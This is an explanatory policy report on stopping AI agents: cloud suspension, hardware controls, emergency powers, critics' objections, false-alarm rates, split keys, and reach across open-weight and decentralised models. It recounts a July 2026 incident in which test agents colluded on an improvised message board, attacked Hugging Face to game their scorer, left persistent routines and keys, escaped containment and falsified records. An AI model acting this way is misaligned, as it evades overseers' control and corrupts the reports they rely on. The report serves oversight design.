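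The operator also has to write suitable rules. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise every kind of unwanted behaviour. The ordering agent bought its gloves from an approved marketplace with a valid token, so Sentry might not have stopped the purchase unless someone had set a quantity limit.

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry needs supported hardware. NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into every computing and storage system in its new Vera Rubin range, so many new data centres will have the necessary chip. At launch, however, NVIDIA listed the OpenShell software as available but gave no date for Sentry. Both cloud companies hosting the clinics' agents would also need to use Sentry, and a quarantine on one cloud would not in itself stop the agent on the other.

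### What a cloud company can do today

Cloud companies can stop a customer without new chips. Ansari rates suspension as usable now because these companies already suspend accounts and limit how many AI chips a customer can use.

Suspending an account can stop ordinary software as well as AI models. If the cloud company suspended the procurement firm's account, the ordering agent would stop, and so would the Friday repeat order if its timer ran on that account. But the firm's twenty other practices would lose their orders too.

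The company could instead shut down a single cluster, a group of linked machines. This would work well against a customer who was running a large open-weight model on rented chips, since the customer's website and records could stay up. Shutting down a cluster that a developer used to serve its own customers would be much more drastic, because those customers' agents would also stop unless the developer had spare machines elsewhere.

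Cutting a network link leaves the machines running but prevents the agents on them from reaching outside services or one another. This preserves the machines' memory and logs for investigators. But it could interrupt a payment halfway, so the clinics would still have to check what had gone through. NVIDIA now offers cloud companies a way to manage these network controls from a separate chip, out of reach of the customer's software and of any agent that has taken over that software.

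A customer suspended by one cloud company can move to another, perhaps in a country with looser rules. Cloud companies cannot suspend people who use their own machines.

The cloud company may also have trouble deciding which customers to suspend. It can see how many chips a customer uses, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it. But harmful and harmless agents both run already-trained models, so detecting training would not tell them apart.

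*Beyond Training* (2026) looks at 20 controls on models already in use and finds that 12 have a close equivalent in hardware. For example, limiting how fast a customer can send requests corresponds to slowing down a chip. The request limit can apply to one customer, while slowing a chip affects everyone using it. When both are available, it makes sense to try the request limit first and keep the hardware control for cases where nobody at the service can or will act.

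### An emergency power over infrastructure

A cloud company may be reluctant to suspend a valuable customer, and an open-weight model may have no developer who can step in. Perez therefore proposes a public emergency power to order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, which includes the data centres and networks that agents run on. Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, this power could reach agents that run on rented chips without any help from a developer. (California's November report also gives cloud companies a role.)

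He pairs this power with a duty to keep a working means of stopping agents at each site where someone could halt them. Regulators and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. His data suggest that the duty may matter more than the power. He had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the technical means were usually what was missing for agentic systems, while legal authority was more often missing for informational and economic harms. If that pattern holds, officials with a new emergency power might often order a company to stop its agents when it had no way to do so.

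Even a company that can comply may stop far more than the government asked. The June order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality. The last restrictions on access did not end until 1 July. A cloud company ordered to stop "the agents behind an attack" would have the same difficulty if it knew only who paid each bill. An order that named accounts, clusters or network links would be easier to follow, but somebody would first have to trace the agents to them.

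Better customer records would help. A 2023 executive order required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers the order evidence that such reporting is workable, though nobody had tested it on customers trying to deceive their provider.

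## The case against a general switch

A general switch can halt a widely used AI model for everybody. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that such a switch would itself be dangerous. In the strongest version of their argument, emergencies that only a federal order could end are rare, and officials would probably act too late when one came, but the switch could be misused on any day. Over the years, somebody would be more likely to use it by mistake or for a bad reason than to end a real emergency, and each wrong use would cut off the hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on the model.

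Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes much of the case against a general switch in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists for the Washington Examiner, also predicts that a switch would endanger infrastructure. The article favors rules on testing, secure design and resilience instead.

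### A minimum standard and a lost market

Thierer thinks companies would meet the government's requirements and then stop competing on safety, which would create a "false baseline". His example is drones, for which the United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market.

The comparison is loose, because drone companies needed permission before they could fly, while the Act requires no approval before a model's release. Developers also seem to compete little over shutdown, so a legal minimum would have little competition to weaken. Perez compared the leading developers' safety frameworks and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. Still, a company could pass an inspection of its switch and then never improve it. Publishing how long each developer took to halt a test system would give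 companies something to compete on. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, tells ITPro that a switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' promises, but customers could verify the controls only if somebody published the test results.

Thierer's other commercial worry is that American law could put American developers at a disadvantage because it does not bind Chinese ones. The direct cost looks modest, since developers can already cut customers off, but losing foreign customers would be more serious. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* suggests that foreign governments would be reluctant to run American agents knowing that their makers must keep a remote switch.

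Foreign governments have some reason to worry. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, many allied governments were using one of them to find security flaws in critical systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). But that happened without a kill-switch law, so foreign buyers face the risk whether or not Congress passes one. A law that clearly stated the grounds for a shutdown and when it would end might even reassure them, though the federal bill sets no end date for a shutdown.

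### Vague powers and bad motives

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The federal bill does name an official, but it leaves its widest power undefined and describes loss of control so loosely that the glove-buying agent might qualify. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises a similar question for companies whose software includes AI: should the vendor or the customer's chief information officer press the button? Better drafting could fix most of these problems, so the objection counts more against the bill's current wording than against switches in general.

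Careful drafting offers less protection against an official who intends to abuse the power. Thierer considers a government switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and sees a threat to free speech. In 2010 members of Congress proposed an emergency power over the internet, then abandoned it, partly because of fears for free speech and partly because it would have created a single point of failure.

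A recent case supports him. In February and March 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. If she is right, officials have already used a national-security power against an AI developer because of what it said, and a shutdown order could hurt such a company much faster.

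Leaving out the switch or hiding it can also harm people. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Railways kept their passenger alarms even though people misuse them. One British operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways fine people for misuse and have also given passengers less direct control. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

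### Leaving each company to control its own agents

Many security practitioners would focus on local controls. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security helps businesses see what agents are doing, compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out, using familiar methods such as attack detection. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload an identity, so a company can cut one off with the cloud controls it already has. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would also send agents' calls through a gateway that checks for odd behaviour, such as a sudden jump in calls or repeated refusals.

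Local stops are easier than global ones. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building could be as simple as pulling a plug, while a global stop might mean shutting down the internet. The best evidence for local control comes from Hugging Face, which stopped the July intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A federal order could not have done that, because nobody knew whom to send it to.

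But attackers kept out of one company can try the next. A chain of dental clinics is also likely to have much weaker defences than a technology platform. Even if the chain controlled its own agents perfectly, it could not halt the procurement firm's ordering agent. Local control is the right first defence, but it does not justify having no others.

### What a sudden stop costs

The critics are right that stopping can do harm. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause a leak, so regulators require orderly shutdowns. Under American workplace law, even a court order against an imminent danger must let the people needed for a shutdown stay and end operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

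Government-ordered stops can also have large economic costs. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A study cited by Perez estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The ban's effects are hard to separate from the spill's, but the ban covered every deepwater rig, including those with no known fault. A general AI switch would likewise cut off service to all customers, including those whose systems had no known fault.

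There seem to be no comparable figures for AI. Nobody appears to have measured what customers lost during the June withdrawal, so claims about the damage a sudden shutdown would do rest mostly on expert opinion. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio expects workflows to break overnight. Guccione thinks small companies would suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

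When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it allowed six months for the transition. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. An emergency order could not allow six months, though even a few minutes' notice would help.

A stop order can take effect at once and still let work in progress finish safely. In 2019, after two crashes, the US aviation regulator immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but let aircraft already in the air complete their planned landings. A stop order for agents could likewise forbid new tasks immediately and give each agent a short time to finish or reverse its current step. Agents carrying out an attack should not get this extra time.

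Customers also need a way to work without the model. Guccione recommends an inventory of every important process that depends on AI, and Barlet suggests arranging alternative models. But the alternatives have limited capacity. If the stopped model was handling half of all requests, the remaining providers would have to double their output to serve everyone, so the clinics should also know how to order gloves by telephone.

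People have to practise, too. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are required to abandon them all, according to research Perez cites. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about emergency buttons after the fatal escalator accident in February. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but the clinics could run their own test by working without their agents for one afternoon each quarter.

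### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms are a better argument against automatic shutdowns than anything the critics say about innovation. Suppose a detector watches 10,000 agent systems. On average, a system becomes dangerous once in 100,000 system-days (a system-day is one system running for one day). The detector catches 99% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe days. These figures are only assumptions, but they describe a very good detector. The chance that an alarm is real is

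(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. There would be about ten false alarms a day and a real one roughly every ten days. If any alarm automatically shut down the model that all these systems used, the model would go down ten times a day, almost always for nothing.

Most alarms would be false because dangerous cases are rare. Catching every dangerous case instead of 99% would barely change that. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level would help more, but even then only about 9% of alarms would be real.

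A 1% chance of danger can still justify a stop. If the stop does the same harm whether or not the alarm is real, it is justified when it would prevent more than about 100 times that harm. Holding the ordering agent's payments for ten minutes barely affects the clinics, so it is worth doing at every alarm. Without better evidence, shutting down a model that hospitals use would be justified only to prevent an enormous disaster.

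Further checks can supply that evidence. The table covers 10 million system-days with 100 real dangers. It assumes that each later check confirms 95% of the real dangers and 1% of the false alarms that reach it, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Stage | Real dangers flagged | False alarms remaining | Share that are real | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | Slow the agent and hold payments or deletions |
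| After a second check | 94 | 100 | 48% | Pause the agent and those working with it |
| After a third check | 89 | 1 | 99% | Halt the group, and more if necessary |

Every check also misses some real dangers, so 11 of the 100 never reach the last stage. Checks also take time, and agents can do a lot of damage while people investigate. The first response should therefore be automatic and immediate, but mild enough that nobody minds if it was unnecessary. This makes the Act's graduated measures more useful than their optional status suggests.

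In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) also favour the least disruptive measure that would end an incident, because broader stops cause more collateral damage. They accept that a broader stop may be justified when, for example, an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

Automatic full halts make sense in some settings, such as a laboratory testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced. Danger there might arise once in 1,000 system-days, so about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Halting a test also cuts off no customers.

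Too many alarms with harmless causes also make people slow to recognise a real one. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a common, long-standing problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. If people can't see a graded response happening, they may overreact instead. After passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm in 2013 and saw little or no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Whoever reports a dangerous agent should quickly hear what the operator has done about it.

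### The switch as a target

The CyberScoop piece calls a compulsory switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers can exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit that access.

As the piece acknowledges, the Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, while an AI switch would put a service's availability at risk. The Clipper Chip also gave the government its own access, whereas under the Act officials would order a company to use the company's own controls. Developers already have controls for suspending customers, and a thief who obtained them could cause an outage today. The Act might still increase the danger by encouraging companies to combine many separate controls into one that stops everything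 quickly.

Attackers have targeted safety systems before. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware. An attacker who controlled an AI developer's switch might likewise disable it before launching an attack, so that it failed when operators tried to use it.

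Triton shows that a safety system can become a weakness, but plants wouldn't necessarily be safer without one. Investigators discovered the malware only because the controllers went into a failed state and shut the plant down by accident. Engineers commonly design such systems so that a fault moves the plant towards a safe state. Copying this exactly for AI would be risky, because an attacker could cause an outage just by damaging the switch. A better default might be to limit agents to read-only access until somebody repairs the switch.

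### The Pentagon ruling

The Pentagon has argued in court that a developer's power over its model is a danger, although some lawmakers want developers to keep an off-switch. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic presented a supply-chain risk under a federal procurement law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the parallel California case, government lawyers warned that Anthropic could try to disable its technology, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

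Anthropic replied that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that the company also told the court it had no "kill switch" there and could not see how the military used the model.

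On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national-security work. If a vendor's influence over its model makes the vendor a security risk, a law requiring every large developer to keep an off-switch would give the Pentagon a reason to distrust them all. A developer could avoid that suspicion by having no switch on military networks, but it would then break any shutdown law that covered those networks.

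The ruling does not make an off-switch a security risk in itself, but its reasoning would help an official who wanted to treat one that way. At the hearing in May, Katsas said to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and concentrated on the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer stressed a lack of trust in the company. The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, according to the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

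The decision may not last. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. In the California case, Judge Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

A shutdown law could avoid the conflict by giving the switch to whoever runs the network. The Pentagon would then have to keep and test its own switch for the models on its classified systems, and the developer would have no access to that switch. Foreign governments could ask for the same arrangement on their own servers, since they have as much reason as the Pentagon to fear a switch that someone else controls. The drawback is that nobody outside the military could stop the military's agents.

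### Split keys, narrow scope and public logs

The simplest protection against abuse is to limit what each person can stop. Salesforce already sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). One employee could be allowed to halt an agent, while halting an account would require two people and halting a model would require people from separate organisations.

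Requiring several keys makes abuse harder but can delay a stop. Suppose five people hold keys. Each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, each holder has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, and all these events are independent.

| Keys needed | Chance that thieves get enough in a year | Chance that enough holders answer in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 4.9% | 99.999% |
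| Two of five | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 99.1% |
| All five | Almost zero | 59% |

Requiring two or three keys gives most of the protection and slows the switch only slightly. Requiring all five would make the switch useless in about four emergencies out of ten. These figures hold only if the keys are truly separate. If all five holders work for the developer and use the same login system, one break-in could expose every key. A sensible group of holders might include the developer, a cloud company, an independent evaluator and the government.

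Split keys do little if the holders all agree to a bad order, so outsiders need to be able to see what the holders did. A public log could record who ordered each stop, what it covered, the grounds for it, and when it ended. Perez notes that the June directive to Anthropic is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether it was justified. Publishing an order during an attack might help the attackers, so officials could publish a digital fingerprint of the order immediately and the full text a few weeks later. Anyone could then check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons afterwards.

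## Can a stop reach every part of the system?

Split keys and public logs are useful only if the switch can reach the agents. Supporters of a developer's switch expect a few orders to stop most dangerous agents, while Perez expects activity to continue elsewhere after a stop at one point. Both could be right about different systems. One company's agents on a hosted model should be the easiest to stop, and a model that volunteers run across their home computers should be the hardest.

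### One operator using a hosted model

Suppose the clinics ran all four agents themselves, in one cloud account and on one developer's model. Ending the processes, suspending the account or cutting off access to the model would each halt every agent. Orders already sent to suppliers would remain, as would anything the clinics had forgotten they were running.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls it "singular governance" when one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system without asking anyone else.

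In July 2026, OpenAI was in an even better position to stop its agents, because it had made their models, started them and controlled the research environment they ran in. Its staff began investigating the agents' activity on 27 June and shut down the last known copy of the main model's family on 29 July.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a message board that other agents had improvised on an internal server, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They used passwords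 that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | They take the compromised server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
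| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and begins containing them |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | They find and shut down one more version from that family |

OpenAI could have stopped the test on its own on 27 June. That alone might not have prevented the attack, since later tests could have gone wrong in the same way. Repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. A halt would still have given investigators time to understand the message board, whose importance the people leading the response had not grasped. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted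 it to act sooner.

The attack also gives some evidence of what happens when a group loses its coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues had identified. They could not determine why the runs ended. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little there that helped them trick the scorer, but other agents were still working inside the company's systems the next day.

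Ending an agent's run did not remove any keys or programs it had left behind, either. Some agents had set up automatic routines to send information to the message board after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the server. A complete stop therefore has to include a search for leftover keys and programs, or the next group of agents may have access to them.

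In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. But they missed a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from some stage of its training). Although OpenAI was the company best placed to know what was still running, the checkpoint ran for six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. It was handling little traffic, and OpenAI does not report that it attacked anybody.

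### Finding an agent's owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff stopped the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. The agents had been hard to trace because they worked from many short-lived sandboxes and passed instructions through public services. When the company published its account, it did not know whose agents they were, which model they ran on, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last of about 17,600 recorded actions came on 13 July, about four and a half days after the first.

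This stop protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI, which operated the agents, did not know that they were involved. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network started a separate investigation. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible because Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

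So it took a week from the cut-off to identify the operator. (Perez's count of four days starts from Hugging Face's announcement.) During that week, a developer's switch was of no use to the victim, Hugging Face, because it didn't know which developer to ask. A government could only have ordered every large developer to search its own systems or shut them down. An ID for each agent might not have helped much, since these agents were using other people's credentials.

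Stopping a system requires knowing who owns it, and comparing records may be the quickest way to find out. Hugging Face held a server name and a list of stolen credentials, and OpenAI held matching files. If victims could send such clues to all the large developers and cloud companies at once, finding a match might take hours instead of a week. The companies would need to agree on a format beforehand and have someone on duty to run the search. They would also need to protect the victim's secrets, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the credentials rather than the credentials themselves.

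OpenAI and Hugging Face at least did business with each other. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and expects it would have caused an international crisis. In such a case, the victim might have no one to call, and its government might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. A way to contact foreign developers would help even if no government could order them to do anything.

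### Several companies working on one task

When several companies' agents share a task, knowing who owns each agent is not enough to stop them all. Each company can halt its own agents, and each service the agents use can refuse their credentials. If the agents all use one developer's model, the developer can halt them too. If a company responds late or not at all, its agents keep running. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

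Reid and colleagues distinguish two arrangements of this kind. Under "federated governance", companies put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules, and no single company can control the whole. In "open environments", agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. The less of the system a company governs itself, the more its controls depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

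The clinics' system falls between the two. The clinics have a contract with the procurement firm, but neither has agreed with the courier on rules for stopping agents. The contract could require the firm to have somebody on call at all hours, list every agent working on the clinics' orders, and confirm within ten minutes that a cancelled job has stopped. A marketplace could impose the same terms on every company that wants to trade there. These terms would also limit the damage if a stop command got lost in a delegation chain, because the clinics would know whom to call.

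One option Reid and colleagues consider for an open environment is to restrict what an agent may do. The clinics could let their purchasing agent deal only with five suppliers they know. They would miss some bargains, but would always know which companies to contact.

The Australian framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it leaves out cases where people break the agreed rules, so it is more useful for preparing cooperative companies than for dealing with a firm that refuses to stop its agents. Existing law offers little help with those cases. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI and found that none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop.

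### Phones and machines that go offline

A device with no connection cannot receive a stop command or a notice that someone has revoked its credentials, but its offline actions are also limited. The delivery agent on the stock manager's phone can keep planning deliveries, but it cannot book a van until the phone reconnects, and by then the courier may have instructions to refuse the agent's bookings. The phone should check for a stop command before it sends anything it has saved.

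A robot is more worrying because it can do physical harm without a connection. It needs a stop button that works locally and a safe state it can reach by itself.

For everything else, the best available stop is a software permission that expires unless the device goes online to renew it. This works like a hardware licence, but it is much easier to defeat than a circuit in a chip because the device's owner could alter the program or perhaps just set the clock back.

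Choosing how long the permission lasts is difficult because a shorter one stops unreachable agents sooner after an order but also interrupts more agents when no stop has been ordered. Suppose a company has 1,000 devices, a tenth of them are offline at any moment, and offline spells are exponentially distributed with an average of eight hours. When the company orders a stop, 900 devices receive it at once. About five are still out of contact a day later, and the last one reconnects after 41 hours on average. A 24-hour permission guarantees that no agent works for longer than a day after the order. But the fleet has about 300 offline spells a day, and 5% of them last more than 24 hours, so about 15 agents a day would stop unnecessarily. With a 12-hour permission, the number rises to 67.

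Fifteen needless stops a day may be acceptable for an agent that books deliveries, because the owner can restart it by reconnecting. They would be much harder to accept for a machine that looks after a patient where reception is poor. The permission could then cover only the machine's riskier functions, so that it could carry on with the rest without it.

### Open-weight models on private servers

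A developer cannot shut down a model that someone else has downloaded and is running. The operator running it can still stop its own agents, outside services can refuse the agents' requests, and a cloud company can suspend an operator that rents its servers. If the operator owns the servers and refuses to help, officials have to find the building and enter it or cut its power. Shutting down one operator does not affect other people's copies of the model.

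*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses "shutdownability", the ability to halt an AI model's training or use, and argues that releasing a model's weights does not put it beyond control. Running a model at scale still takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford, and those chips are usually in large clusters. Governments can therefore intervene at the clusters even when they cannot recall the weights.

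The argument depends heavily on what "at scale" means. Suppose one server with eight AI chips can run a large open-weight model for 50 agents at a time and uses 10 kilowatts. Running 700 agents, the number that attacked Hugging Face, would take 14 servers and 140 kilowatts, about as much power as 110 American households use by Kryś and colleagues' own comparison. The largest training runs use more than 700 times as much. Fourteen servers are expensive, but a mid-sized company or a successful criminal group could buy them and keep them in an ordinary building. A single agent needs less hardware. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure commented that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, for this sort of security work.

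Open-weight models have also become much more common since Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Park, writing for the news site Forkast and citing a CNBC investigation, reports that the Chinese share of OpenRouter's business traffic rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to as much as 46% in one week by mid-2026.

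OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, so they may not be typical, but its records also leave out anyone who runs a model privately. This is one reason two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned in their 20 November report that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models. Their seven-month investigation found the models widespread in the American economy but hard to track, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen want the models out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Officials would have to find the models before they could remove or stop them.

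Every request in the OpenRouter figures could have been stopped, because it went through OpenRouter to a company hosting the model, and either could refuse it. The chairmen's examples are similar. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot may have no way to halt Cursor's agents, but Anysphere can cut off its own customers. Control has moved from the company that trained the model to the company that serves it, so a law aimed only at the original developer would miss the company able to stop the agents. The copies that nobody can easily reach are the private ones, and no one seems to have counted them.

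A way to disable private copies would also have drawbacks, as the July attack showed. Hugging Face's staff first used hosted models to study the intruders' commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours work that would usually take days. If a government had turned off every copy of GLM-5.2 because it suspected that the attackers were using it, the defenders would have lost their best tool without any effect on the attackers, who were using OpenAI's models.

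### Models run across volunteers' computers

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company uses several data centres and can still stop all of them. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute computers over the internet and no central body coordinates them. In a true peer-to-peer network, where the computers organise themselves, there would be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". If some computers dropped out, the rest would rearrange the work and accept replacements.

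The same could apply to running a model. Suppose a network splits a model into ten sections, all of which it needs to run, and five volunteers hold a copy of each section. If officials shut down half of the computers at random, the chance that at least one copy of every section survives is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 73%. If they shut down 80%, the chance falls to 2%, but with 20 volunteers per section it would still be 89%. These figures ignore volunteers who join in the meantime.

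The network would be slow. If each word of a reply had to pass through ten homes, each adding a delay of a twentieth of a second, a 500-word reply would take more than four minutes. A group of agents could still do harm at that speed, but it would struggle to keep up with defenders using a hosted model.

Nobody had built a fully decentralised training network when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Start-ups had trained models of about ten billion parameters on chips across several continents, but these were weaker than other models of that size. Most networks also kept something central that a stop could target, such as a server that combined the volunteers' work or an organisation that assigned it. But removing these central parts was an openly stated goal, and work had begun on running models in the same way. The potential supply of computers is large. Folding@home, a volunteer project for scientific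 computing, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although running a large AI model is a very different kind of work.

When a network of agents has no centre, the main way left to stop them is to block them at the services they want to use. This is subject to the usual delays, and agents with stolen credentials may still get through. Volunteers might agree to shut down a dangerous agent if asked, but each would have to decide individually.

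### Timing the last agent

Much of the disagreement about whether a stop can reach every part of a system persists because hardly anyone has published measurements. The most useful measurement would be the time from a stop order to the last action by any agent it covers. An average stopping time across agents would be misleading because one agent that keeps running can start others.

Several companies could test whether a stop reaches every agent by running a harmless shared task, such as buying imaginary gloves from a test marketplace. An outside examiner would secretly add some agents, including one on an offline phone and one running an open-weight model on a rented server, and would later order a stop without warning. The services would record the time of each agent's last contact. These logs are better evidence than the agents' own records, which agents can falsify. Wijk and colleagues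 found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified some entries, though only in small tests.

The hidden agents would help to estimate how many others the companies had missed. If responders stopped 450 ordinary agents and 18 of the 20 hidden ones, they probably found about 90% of the total, which suggests that about 50 ordinary agents were still running. This estimate is reliable only if the hidden agents are about as hard to find as the ordinary ones. Even if responders stopped all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of agents (at the 95% confidence level). To bring that limit below 1%, the examiner would have to hide about 300 agents, and responders would have to stop all of them.

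A separate drill could time how long it takes to find an agent's owner. The examiner would give one company the traffic from an unlabelled agent and wait for the right operator to confirm that it owned the agent. In July, confirmation took seven days from the cut-off, and OpenAI then needed another nine days to shut down the last version of the model it knew about.

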